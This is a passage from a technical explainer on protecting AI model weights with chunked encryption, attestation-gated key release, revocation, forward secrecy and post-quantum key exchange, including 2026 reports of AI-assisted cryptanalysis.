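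*Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance* (Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues, 2018) describes STREAM, a construction that solves most of this through the nonce. Each chunk's nonce combines a number shared by the whole file, the chunk's position, and a flag that marks the last chunk. If someone swaps chunks 5 and 9, the server tries to decrypt both with the wrong nonces, and neither tag matches. If someone deletes a chunk from the middle, all the later ones are in the wrong position. If someone cuts off the end of the file, the new final chunk lacks the flag.

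A chunk from another version also fails if that version had a different file number or data key. The developer can also put the model's name and version in the associated data, which the tag protects.

A server with several GPUs may want to load different parts of the file at the same time. In *Random-Access AEAD for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption*, Fábrega, Len and colleagues (2026) proved that STREAM remains secure when a program encrypts and decrypts chunks in any order. They also found that neither STREAM nor Google's Tink complies with FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which permits only a few ways of choosing nonces, such as using 96 random bits. Their own scheme, FLOE, which they designed with the cloud data company Snowflake, does comply.

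This could matter to a developer with government customers. It need not reduce security, because the chance that any two of 14,902 random nonces match is about one in 700 billion billion.

### CryptoTensors

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns many of these ideas into a working file format. It extends Safetensors, a popular format for publishing language models. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, and the tensors follow.

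CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor as one AES-GCM message under its own random key, then encrypts these keys with a master key. The nonces, tags and encrypted keys go into the header, so the encrypted tensors have the same lengths and positions as before and existing software can still find them. This adds about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors.

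The header stays readable, and its list of names and shapes reveals a good deal about the architecture, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a developer may want to hide.

The header also contains the access rules, written in a policy language called Rego. The program that loads the model checks one set of rules against its own machine, and a key service checks another set before it releases the master key. Zhu and colleagues assume that this service is trustworthy and leave its protection out of their design. They also assume that the attacker has the file but not the keys. CryptoTensors is ordinary software and keeps the decrypted tensors in memory, so the machine's administrator could read them unless a TEE prevents it.

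Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with two common programs for running language models, Transformers and vLLM. Encryption raised the loading time for Qwen3-32B from 21 to 108 seconds with Transformers and from 7.6 to 112 seconds with vLLM. The models then generated text almost as fast as they did without encryption, because the software decrypts each tensor only once.

AES decryption accounts for little of the delay. Loading one encrypted tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055 seconds. The program spent nearly all the rest copying data and converting it for use in Python. If the vLLM times grew in proportion to size, an encrypted 1 TB model would take nearly half an hour to load, compared with about two minutes unencrypted. Decryption at the measured speed would take only three minutes of that half hour, so better software could probably remove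 most of the delay.

CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a tenth of the tensors in an 8-billion-parameter model added only about 5 percent to the time it took to save the file. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts. This may make sense for a company that has adapted a public model, since a thief can download the rest anyway. It looks risky for a fully secret model. The experiment measured time and memory but didn't test how much a thief could do with the unencrypted tensors.

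### What a signature adds

Like wrapping a key with HPKE, encrypting the weights does not prove that they came from the developer. If 100 servers share the data key, an intruder on any one of them could use it to encrypt a different model, and the other 99 would accept the file.

A *digital signature* closes this gap. The developer signs the file with a private key that the servers never receive, and each server checks the signature with the matching public key. The servers can therefore verify files but cannot sign new ones. A signature does not hide the file's contents, so the developer still has to encrypt the weights.

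Signing can help protect against theft, because a false file can help a thief. Older model files in Python's Pickle format can run arbitrary code when opened, and on an approved server that code might be able to reach the real weights. Safetensors removes this particular danger because its files contain only data.

In CryptoTensors, the signature also protects the access rules. Without it, someone could rewrite the header to let his own machine qualify for the master key. Both the loading program and the key service therefore check the signature before relying on the rules. They must identify the developer's signing keys independently of the header, because an attacker could change the public key location given there to point to his own key.

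The developer can sign a short list that identifies every chunk instead of signing the terabyte directly. For 14,902 chunks, a list of 32-byte hashes takes about 477 KB. The AES-GCM tags would make a shorter list, but someone with the data key can construct different data that fits an existing tag. *Random-Access Authenticated Encryption* (Sullivan, 2026) offers an option that hashes each encrypted chunk and combines the hashes into one value for the whole file. If the developer authenticates that value, for instance by signing it, even people with the data key cannot substitute a chunk unnoticed.

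An old version of the model still has a valid signature, so an attacker can replace the entire current file with an earlier one. Sullivan leaves this problem to the surrounding system. The server has to check which version is current using a source the attacker does not control.

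## Deciding which hardware may receive the key

HPKE does not verify whose public key the developer is using, and a key from an approved server looks the same as one from a thief's laptop. So before sending anything, the developer must check that the matching private key is inside approved hardware running approved software.

### A permanent device key or a fresh one

One solution is for the manufacturer to build a permanent key pair into each chip and publish a certificate for the public key. The developer can then wrap the data key for a particular chip at any time, even if the server is switched off or offline. However, the certificate identifies only the chip, and a customer who owns the server chooses its software. If the chip unwrapped the data key for any program, the customer could write one that saves the key. The chip would therefore need its own way to restrict the key to approved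 software.

The alternative is a *recipient's fresh key*, a key pair that the receiving machine makes inside its TEE for one launch. The chip still needs a permanent key, but only for signing. The chip signs an attestation that contains the fresh public key and a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash that identifies the software the machine has loaded. The developer can then check the software and the key together.

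Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) describe both kinds of key in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the American non-profit MITRE and two security companies. In the current systems they describe, the chipmaker fuses the signing key into the hardware and publishes the certificates that others need to check its signatures, while the TEE generates its own keys for each session.

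A fresh key requires an online exchange at every launch, which is a problem for an isolated site. But it lets the developer refuse a machine it previously accepted, and a stolen fresh key opens only the packages for that launch. Both approaches depend on the chip's permanent key staying secret. Anyone who extracts a signing key can forge attestations, and Pogorelec points out that a valid signature does not reveal the theft.

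### The exchange

The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic uses a fresh key. (Pattern Labs is now called Irregular.) A *key-release service* holds the data key and sends it only to machines that pass its checks. The paper calls this service a key management system, or KMS, and other designs call it a key broker. The paper's own list of steps does not include a challenge, but NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a reference architecture for confidential AI, does. With the challenge added, the exchange goes like this:

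1. The program in the server's TEE makes a key pair and opens an encrypted connection to the key-release service. The host computer carries the traffic but cannot read it.
2. The service sends a *challenge*, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs an attestation containing the challenge, the fresh public key and the measurement of the software.
4. The service checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the rest of the attestation with its policy.
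5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key to the fresh public key and sends the result.
6. The program in the TEE decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

In HPKE terms, the service is the sender and the fresh public key is Q. A developer with 100 servers needs 100 of these exchanges, plus another whenever a server restarts and loses the contents of its protected memory.

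The challenge proves that the attestation is new. Spina and colleagues also accept a short-lived timestamp from a trusted clock or a counter in the hardware. Without such proof, a customer could present an attestation from last month, when the server's firmware was still acceptable. But the customer would need the old private key to open the reply, so a replay is less dangerous here than in systems that do not use a fresh key.

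The program in the TEE cannot safely contain any of the developer's secrets, because its files are normally unencrypted and anyone who has them can reverse-engineer them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore describe a generic loader that receives its secrets only after attestation. The same loader can run different models, so the policy also has to specify which models' keys the loader may receive.

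### What the service checks

NVIDIA's verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates, and GPUs in an unapproved state. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, from the same architecture, requires the system to "fail closed", which means it must withhold the key if there is any mismatch.

The most important item is the measurement, a hash of the software, which the service compares with a list of approved values. If somebody changes one line of that software, the hash no longer matches. The developer can find the correct value from its own build of the program if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source code always produces an identical file.

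The customer can run the same check. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), about the company's work with an open-source project called Tinfoil, proposes mutual attestation, in which the model provider checks the TEE before releasing its key and the user checks it before sending private data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the loader's source code, so that no party has to trust code it can't inspect.

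The service must also reject a TEE in debug mode. This mode lets developers observe a program while it runs, so a customer could use it to observe the weights being decrypted.

GPUs complicate the check because they have their own signing keys and produce separate reports. Spina and colleagues require one report from each GPU and reject the whole server if any report fails. If each of the 100 servers has eight GPUs, launching them all means checking 800 GPU reports as well as the reports from the main processors. The reports from one server should all depend on the same challenge. Otherwise, someone could combine a genuine processor report with a GPU report from a different machine.

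An attestation may also cover less software than the developer expects. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's version of Kubernetes, a system for running programs in packages called containers. The hardware measures a whole virtual machine when it starts, before anyone knows which containers it will run. Two groups of containers on the same machine therefore have the same attestation even if they run different programs. A service that relied only on this measurement could give a model's data key to any group on the machine.

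Confidential AI's solution is to give each workload its own identity and include it in the signed attestation. The company's example is a provider that has spent millions of dollars on a specialised model and licenses it to a customer. The customer gets the encrypted weights, but the key goes only to the approved container, and only if it is started with the approved options.

None of these checks necessarily shows which customer is using the machine. NVIDIA's key service therefore confirms the requester's identity separately.

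### Why a relay cannot read the key

A customer who has an approved server could try to get the data key onto an ordinary computer that he controls completely by using a *relay attack*. He has the ordinary computer contact the key-release service, forwards the service's challenge to the approved server, and returns that server's genuine attestation as if it came from the ordinary computer. The service cannot detect the attack from the signature, because the signature is valid.

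The fresh key prevents the customer from benefiting. In the earlier example, the server's private key is 6 and its public key is 8. The attestation contains the 8, so the service uses it to encrypt the data key. The ordinary computer receives the encrypted package but cannot open it without the 6, which is still inside the approved server's TEE. If the customer replaces the 8 with his own public key, such as 10 (private key 3), the signature on the attestation no longer matches and the service refuses to send the data key.

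The protection would fail if the public key arrived alongside the attestation instead of inside it. The customer could then send a genuine attestation with his own public key, and the service would encrypt the data key so that he could decrypt it. Spina and colleagues call including the key in the attestation a *key commitment*, and they require it mainly to prevent relay attacks.

An ordinary TLS connection is not a substitute, because TLS does not show whether the machine at the other end is a TEE. Many data centres also have load balancers that decrypt incoming traffic and re-encrypt it for the server behind them, so the developer's TLS connection ends at the load balancer. Spina and colleagues suggest running a second encrypted channel inside the first, with its own attested key. Wrapping the data key to the fresh key gives much the same protection, since the load balancer cannot decrypt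 the wrapped key.

Security also depends on when the attestation is sent. Spina and colleagues report that a group at the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, formally proved that some designs that put the attestation inside the TLS handshake are vulnerable to relay attacks. Sending it after the handshake protects against these attacks only if the TLS connection runs all the way to the TEE.

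### Who checks the evidence

The key-release service can verify the chipmaker's certificates itself or have another service do it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a workflow in which an attestation service can send the evidence to an online service run by NVIDIA or Intel for checking.

Delegating verification adds another organisation that the developer has to trust. Spina and colleagues distinguish between evidence that anyone can verify with the chipmaker's certificates, evidence that a cloud provider has verified, and evidence that the chipmaker's online service has verified. They don't rank these options, because the right choice depends on whom the recipient already trusts.

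A developer that wants to protect its model weights from the cloud provider should not rely on that provider to certify the machines. Using the chipmaker's online service is more reasonable, because the developer already has to trust the chip. The service is still an additional target, since an attacker who took it over could make it approve a fake machine.

### Where to put the key-release service

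Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service. They differ mainly in who could get around the policy.

| Location | Main advantage | Who could overrule the policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS, in the developer's account | Often has built-in support for checking TEEs | The cloud provider, or anyone who can edit the policy in the developer's account | The developer must trust both the provider and the account |
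| A machine that the developer owns | The cloud provider does not control it | The developer's administrators, or an intruder on the machine | The developer must build the service and connect to it over an outside network |
| Inside the serving TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | Whoever can get different software approved for the TEE | The TEE may have nowhere to store keys permanently |

The cloud provider's key management service (KMS) is the most convenient option. Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate its risk with a hypothetical intruder who has taken over a developer's administrator account at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The intruder can find the encrypted weights in cloud storage, identify the KMS key that protects them, and edit the access policy to give himself permission to decrypt. He doesn't need to forge an attestation, because the new policy doesn't require one.

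A good key management service (KMS) never reveals its keys, so a thief can't copy the key and needs permission to use it. Anyone who can edit the key's access policy can therefore decrypt the weights, even if the current policy excludes them. A developer that checks every server's attestation but lets a dozen employees edit the policy still has to trust all twelve, and the security of their computers.

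Moving the service to the developer's own machine protects against the cloud provider and against a stolen cloud account, but somebody still has to administer the new machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats its architecture does not cover. So Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that the move eliminates the risk of a thief editing the policy seems too strong. The developer also takes on the difficult job of validating attestations, and a mistake could let in a malicious program.

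The third option is the closest to RAND's requirement for SL4 and SL5 that the key originate in the TEE and stay there, but it is also the hardest to build. Some current TEEs have no permanent storage and no repeatable source of secret random numbers, so a restart would destroy the key. The developer could keep one TEE running at all times and store the key in its memory, but this complicates the engineering. If 100 servers shared one encrypted file, the developer would also need a safe way to copy the key from the first TEE to the other 99.

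As a compromise, Confidential AI runs the key broker in a TEE separate from the servers that run the model, so the operator of the broker's machine can't simply read the keys from memory. But whoever writes the policy has the same power as before.

The location of the key service matters most when the customer owns the hardware. NVIDIA offers its architecture to vendors that want to deploy frontier and proprietary models in environments their customers control. The model provider loads its keys and release policy into an on-premises KMS. If the customer runs that KMS, software rules alone are not enough to protect the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone other than the model owner who hosts the service under such rules could technically decrypt the weights if they can get the encrypted file. NVIDIA makes a separate "key-release authority" responsible for releasing keys, and by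 default this authority does not administer the servers.

Both designs call for a log of the service's decisions, wherever the service is. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. An intruder would then have only brief opportunities to use it.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's draft standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), is meant to make the release policy explicit and harder to change. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published in September 2026. A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for decrypting them, including the approved measurements and the evidence the hardware must provide. It is signed by both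 the model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key-release service.

The exchange resembles the one above, with a single-use challenge and a fresh public key bound to the attestation. The main addition is the joint signature. An administrator working for the custodian cannot write a new policy alone, because it also needs the builder's signature.

Valid signatures are not enough, because a thief could write his own manifest and sign it with two new keys. The broker therefore has to know in advance which manifest to accept. Siddique stresses that valid signatures alone give no authority to a policy supplied by the requester. This moves part of the risk to whoever configures the broker, since an administrator who can change the accepted manifest or replace the broker's software could still get around the builder's conditions.

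Pogorelec reports OPAQUE's claims that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Comparing builds helps check that the published software matches its source code, but it doesn't test security.

The tests that the public can run are much more limited. The introductory example runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder instead of a real key. When Siddique ran it with version 0.28.2 of the kit, the broker released the placeholder for an approved measurement and refused to release it for a different one.

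A larger public suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. All 91 passed, but they use artificial certificates instead of the chipmakers' real ones and do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. Siddique himself calls the result a "reference self-test, not independent certification".

The suite is reasonable evidence that the broker's rules work as written. It can't show that the software would recognise a forged GPU report, which is a serious omission for a system meant to protect weights on GPUs. The evidence from real hardware is OPAQUE's account of its own tests, so a developer considering WCM would need to repeat those tests on the machines it plans to use. The specification has not reached version 1.0 and may change.

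Even a perfect implementation would show only that a server is running software on the approved list. Siddique notes that if an approved program can export the weights, approval does not remove that ability.

### Renewing permission

The attestation at launch describes the server at that moment. Spina and colleagues warn that a program can pass this check and later load unauthorised code or come under an intruder's control, and that most current systems would not detect this.

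WCM deals with this by making permission temporary. The server has to renew it at regular intervals. A server that fails to renew must stop answering requests and wipe the data key from its memory.

Spina and colleagues propose checking the server continually, by default every 60 seconds. Software inside the TEE examines the operating system and the running programs, then sends a signed verdict to the organisation that relies on the server. If no report arrives within a time limit, for which they recommend twice the reporting interval, the system counts this as a failure. After a failure, the key service revokes the server's keys. Spina and colleagues recommend setting up a replacement server from scratch instead of repairing the old one.

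Two minutes may be long enough to steal a model. A server with an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second can send 150 GB in that time, and RAND's rule of thumb suggests that 100 GB of the example model would be useful to a thief. Frequent checks are therefore better at limiting how long an intruder can misuse a server than at stopping a quick theft.

A server that has already loaded a language model can keep answering questions after the service revokes its keys, because it needs the data key only while it loads the weights. The decrypted weights are then in memory, and the server doesn't have to contact the service again. Spina and colleagues' statement that a program becomes effectively inert once the service revokes its keys is therefore less true of a language model than of a program that has to ask for a key each time it opens a file.

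Revocation therefore works only if the software in the TEE detects that its permission has expired and shuts itself down. Siddique acknowledges two practical difficulties. The server needs a suitable source of time, since a slow clock would make an expired permission seem current. It also has to erase the key from physical memory, and marking the permission as expired does not necessarily do that. The server must erase the decrypted weights too, because a customer who could read them would no longer need the key.

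The developer must also choose how often servers renew their permission. If the interval is one hour, a renewal service outage of more than an hour would stop all 100 servers. If it is one month, a server the developer no longer trusts could keep running for weeks. Frequent renewal also conflicts with keeping the key service offline, unless the developer runs renewal as a separate service with no access to the data key. For a site without a network connection, the developer must accept a long permission or send someone to extend it.

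### Old software that is still approved

A list of approved measurements tends to grow. Each new version of the serving software needs a new entry, and the developer has to keep the old entry for a while so that servers not yet updated can still restart. If someone discovers a security flaw in the old version and nobody removes its entry, a server running that version can still receive the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the resulting attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The attacker runs the old version on genuine hardware and requests the key. The attestation is accurate and the measurement is on the list, so the service releases the key. The attacker then uses the known flaw to take control of the program and decrypt the model. Fixing the flaw in the new version does not help, because the attacker chooses which version to run.

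The developer can prevent this by removing the old measurement as soon as it learns of a serious flaw. Servers that have not updated then cannot restart, so the developer has to weigh the risk of theft against an interruption that is sure to affect some customers. For a frontier model, the interruption is probably less harmful than a theft.

Firmware has the same problem. An attacker may be able to reinstall an old version with a known flaw, and the chip will still produce a valid attestation. Spina and colleagues therefore require the policy to set minimum firmware versions for the processor and the GPU. This works only if the attestation reports the version correctly and someone raises the minimum after each security update.

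Under WCM, the developer also has to withdraw old manifests. A manifest that approved the flawed software last year still has two valid signatures, and a broker that still accepted it would release the key. The broker checks whether anything it relies on has been revoked, but this helps only if the builder and custodian keep the revocation information up to date.

### What revocation cannot recall

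The effect of withdrawing permission depends on what has already happened to the key and the weights.

| Situation when the developer withdraws permission | Effect |
|---|---|
| The server has not received the data key | The server cannot decrypt the weights |
| The server is running approved software that works correctly | The server shuts down when its permission expires |
| An intruder controls the software on a running server | The server may keep working until it restarts and needs the key again |
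| A thief has copied the data key and the encrypted weights | None |
| A thief has copied the decrypted weights | None |

No key-release service can help in the last two cases. The developer can encrypt the weights again under a new key and give that key only to servers it still trusts, but the thief can still decrypt the old file with the old key.

Changing the key protects the next version of the model if the thief no longer has access to an approved server. This protection is less useful if the next version is only a minor update, because the thief already has most of what the developer is trying to protect.

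## What stolen ciphertext is worth if a key leaks later

A thief who copies the encrypted terabyte and the 100 wrapped keys today cannot decrypt any of it, but he can keep it cheaply on one ordinary disk until he can. The theft succeeds if a single useful key leaks, or one part of the cryptography fails, while the weights are still worth having. Developers should assume such thieves exist, because the encrypted file sits in ordinary cloud storage and crosses networks where others can record it.

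### Why the sender's ephemeral key does not help

A scheme has *forward secrecy* if a key stolen later does not open messages recorded earlier. HPKE lacks this protection if the stolen key is the server's private key d. The developer's machine picks a new r for every package and then erases it, but this removes only one of the two ways to calculate the shared point, since rQ = dR. R travels in the package, so a thief who has the package and later gets d can calculate dR.

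In the toy example, the thief records the 19 that the developer sent. A year later he steals the server's private key, 6. He calculates 19⁶ mod 23 and gets 2, the shared value, even though the developer has erased the 15.

Barnes and colleagues say in RFC 9180 that no mode of HPKE has forward secrecy against theft of the recipient's key, because the recipient uses only long-term secrets. In their 2026 draft, they add that the basic mode keeps messages secret only if nobody compromises the recipient's private key "at any point in time".

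HPKE has forward secrecy on the sender's side. An intruder who takes over the developer's machine after it has erased the ephemeral private key r cannot use that key to open recorded packages. This is less useful for model weights than for private messages, because the developer's key-release service normally still has the data key.

### How long the server keeps its private key

The server can provide the missing forward secrecy itself by generating a new key pair for each launch and erasing the private key d after use. The table compares this with longer-lived keys for a developer that releases a new model version every three months, each encrypted under a new data key.

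| Server's private key | Recorded packages that a stolen key opens | Versions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent device key, in use for five years | Every package ever sent to that chip | 20 |
| Key replaced and erased every six months | Those from the current six months | About 2 |
| Fresh key kept until the server shuts down | Those from the current launch | 1 |
| Fresh key erased as soon as it has unwrapped the data key | None | 0 |

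A server needs the private key d only while it unwraps the data key. Keeping d until shutdown adds risk, even though an intruder who can read the server's protected memory could take the decrypted weights instead. Some leaks reveal only a few bytes, which is enough to expose a private key but far too little to copy a terabyte of weights.

*ML-KEM Security Considerations* (Fluhrer, 2025) also recommends, for a newer kind of key exchange, generating a new key pair each time where the protocol allows it and erasing the private key immediately after use. Earlier messages then stay secret even if someone later gains access to the machine by hacking or court order.

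A permanent device key is especially risky because the chip's owner has years to attack it. If someone finds a way to extract the key in 2031, every package sent to that chip since 2026 becomes readable. With fresh keys, a thief who extracts the chip's permanent signing key still can't decrypt anything recorded earlier.

An offline site cannot get the full benefit. If its server has to restart without contacting the key-release service, the site must keep either d or the data key.

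### What has to be erased

Erasing d is not enough if the machine keeps something equivalent to it. Either side might leave behind:

- the random seed that produced d or r, which is as sensitive as the key itself
- the shared secret, or the symmetric key derived from it, which opens the package without d or r
- other intermediate results of the calculation, which Fluhrer says both sides must delete, apart from a few values that anyone can work out from the public key
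- the data key, which the server no longer needs once it has loaded the weights
- copies of any of these in backups, crash reports or snapshots of a virtual machine.

The data key matters most, because it decrypts the stored file directly. A thief who has it does not need the package, so it makes no difference whether the developer wrapped the key with ECIES, HPKE or something stronger. Fresh keys give forward secrecy to the delivery of the data key but not to the file.

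The developer can't erase every copy of the data key after the first delivery, because the servers will need it again when they restart. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key service therefore holds either the data key or another key that unwraps it. Two people exchanging messages can discard each key after reading, but the key service must keep its key for as long as the servers need to open the file.

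Sharing one data key also gives the thief more chances. If 100 servers restart once a month for a year, the key-release service sends 1,200 packages, all containing the same data key. A thief who has recorded them needs only one of the 1,200 private keys to recover it, so a single server that fails to erase a private key properly can expose the data key, even if all the others erase theirs.

Once the developer retires a version of the model, it can destroy every copy of that version's data key, including backups and any key that unwraps it. No key stolen after that will open the thief's file, provided the servers have erased their keys too.

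### What a quantum computer would change

Once d is erased, a thief can no longer steal it but might still calculate it from Q. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly do this. *Post-Quantum and Post-Quantum/Traditional Hybrid Algorithms for HPKE* (Barnes and Connolly, 2025) explains that a large, reliable quantum computer could, even for public keys that an attacker recorded years earlier. This attack is called *harvest now, decrypt later*. It would break RSA key exchange in the same way.

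The thief would need both Q and R. Even if they travelled inside a TLS connection, he could record it and break it with the same machine if it used ordinary elliptic-curve key exchange. Attestations also contain Q, and an operator may well log them, since they are not normally secret.

AES is much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best general quantum attack on a cipher, Grover's search algorithm, reduces the number of steps to roughly the square root of the number of keys. For AES-256 that still leaves 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Barnes and Connolly say that quantum computers do not necessarily require any change to the symmetric ciphers in HPKE, although some compliance rules call for longer keys. AES-128 would have a smaller margin, so a cautious developer would use 256-bit keys for both the weights and the key wrapping, since a thief can attack whichever is weaker.

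The encrypted terabyte is therefore a poor target for a quantum computer, and the 80-byte package is a good one.

Digital signatures are also vulnerable, but replacing them is less urgent because forging a signature in 2036 does not decrypt a file from 2026. Developers have until forgery becomes possible to replace vulnerable signatures, but they need to replace vulnerable key exchange before anyone records it.

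### ML-KEM

The main replacement is *ML-KEM*, which NIST standardised in August 2024. It is a key encapsulation mechanism, so it can take the place of the elliptic-curve calculation in HPKE.

ML-KEM's security comes from equations with small errors in them. The equations 5x + 3y = 21 and 2x + y = 8 give x = 3 and y = 2. If somebody secretly changes each total by a small amount, ordinary algebra gives the wrong answer, though with only two unknowns, trial and error soon finds the right one. ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes, has 768 unknowns and keeps only remainders after division. Nobody knows a practical way to solve such a system, even with a quantum computer. Mathematicians study the problem using regular grids of points called *lattices*.

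The server publishes its equations as a public key. The developer's machine uses them to produce a 32-byte secret and an encapsulation from which the server can recover the same secret. The machine can't choose the secret, so the secret can't be an existing data key. HPKE therefore derives a symmetric key from the secret and uses it to encrypt the data key as before.

### Combining old and new

ML-KEM is much younger than elliptic-curve cryptography, and somebody may yet find a flaw in it. Connolly, Barnes and Grubbs (2026), in *Hybrid PQ/T Key Encapsulation Mechanisms*, describe how to use both. The sender runs each method separately, then puts the results through a key derivation function:

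shared secret = KDF(ML-KEM secret, elliptic-curve secret, both encapsulations, both public keys, a label)

An attacker who knows only one of the two secrets cannot calculate the output. ML-KEM therefore still protects the package if a quantum computer breaks the elliptic curve, and the elliptic curve still protects it from anyone without a quantum computer if a mathematician breaks ML-KEM. The combination also helps if one method has faulty software, such as code whose timing reveals the key. A faster version leaves ML-KEM's encapsulation and public key out of the formula, but needs an extra assumption about ML-KEM to keep the same guarantee.

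A thief who keeps a stolen package could still decrypt it if both methods eventually fail. For example, he might record the package in 2026, learn of a flaw in ML-KEM in 2032 and get access to a quantum computer in 2038.

The standards are nearly ready. ML-KEM is finished, but the document that specifies it for HPKE is still a draft. Barnes and Connolly (2026) revised it on 6 July, and the IETF's list of HPKE documents showed it still with the working group that summer, a stage behind the main HPKE draft. Connolly and colleagues' more general document was on its twelfth numbered revision in July. Another IETF draft defines X-Wing, a ready-made combination of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 meant to suit most uses. A developer that adopts any of these now may have to make small changes later.

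### What the protection costs

The packages get larger because the new encapsulations are longer. The other 48 bytes stay the same.

| Method | Server's public key | Encapsulation | Whole package | 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 80 bytes | 8.0 KB |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 1,136 bytes | 113.6 KB |
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes | 1,168 bytes | 116.8 KB |
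| P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 | 1,665 bytes | 1,665 bytes | 1,713 bytes | 171.3 KB |

Combining X25519 with ML-KEM-768 adds about 109 KB to a one-terabyte delivery, or roughly one part in nine million. The encrypted weights do not change. Fluhrer describes ML-KEM's speed as very good, and each server performs the calculation only once per launch.

The developer has to upgrade every server to get the benefit. Suppose 99 servers use the combined method and one older machine accepts only X25519. A thief with a quantum computer would open that machine's package and get the data key that all 100 share. A proposal presented to an IETF working group therefore requires every recipient of a message that needs post-quantum security to use a post-quantum or combined method.

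When two machines negotiate which method to use, HPKE does not stop an intermediary from pushing them towards a weaker one. The key-release service should therefore refuse the weaker method. Upgrading also does not protect packages that a thief has already recorded, so a developer that made a delivery using X25519 alone in 2026 cannot protect it by switching in 2027.

### What AI found in 2026

During 2026, AI systems became capable of original work on breaking cryptography, which makes old estimates of how long a scheme will last less reliable. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK signs data and does not encrypt it, so the attack would not help a thief decrypt recorded packages.

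The other attack was on a shortened version of AES. Full AES repeats its scrambling step 10 to 14 times, depending on key length, and researchers often test versions with fewer repetitions. The new attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, according to *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (Paganini, 2026). It does not break full AES. Even if a similar gain applied to guessing an AES-256 key, about 2²⁴⁶ guesses would remain.

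The Hacker News (2026) reported that five models also broke schemes in CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released that month. Each model broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier schemes and between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the second tier.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). One presented a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and a related signature scheme, while the other three supported the security of lattice-based cryptography. A panel of cryptographers calculated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Trying every possible 32-byte data key would take only 2²⁵⁶, so the attack is useless in its present form. The panel expected researchers to improve it but could not say whether it would ever become practical.

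The panel also advised organisations to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. Combining X25519 with ML-KEM only partly follows this advice, because of the two, only ML-KEM is designed to resist quantum computers.

Two days later, US agencies made the more worrying announcement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once AI breakthroughs mature.

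The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, is much stronger than the official statements support. Tangermann himself notes in the article that no AI company had announced a break of RSA. Rumours of one had circulated in November, but Martin reported that they were false.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. According to the security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, but the companies did not name the vulnerable algorithms or say what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. Both intend to switch their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, starting with the most critical ones.

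Elliptic curves are an obvious candidate for the flaw, because the recommended remedy replaces public-key methods and leaves AES alone. The newsletter also reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 signing keys in March 2027. This evidence is circumstantial, since browser makers may be bringing forward a change they had already planned. But if the flaw lets an ordinary computer find d from Q, the earlier estimate of ten trillion years for P-256 no longer applies, and a thief with recorded packages may not have to wait for a quantum computer. The combined method would still protect new deliveries, because ML-KEM does not depend on the elliptic curve.

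### How long the weights matter

Recording an encrypted delivery of model weights helps a thief only if he can decrypt it while the weights are still useful. For example, if a suitable attack arrives in four years and the weights stay useful for ten, he has six years to use them.

The commercial value of a model probably falls quickly. GPT-4 was among the best models of 2023 but is now far behind, so a competitor would gain little by decrypting its weights today. If so, stealing ciphertext to decrypt later is a much smaller threat to weights than to diplomatic cables or medical records, which can stay sensitive for decades.

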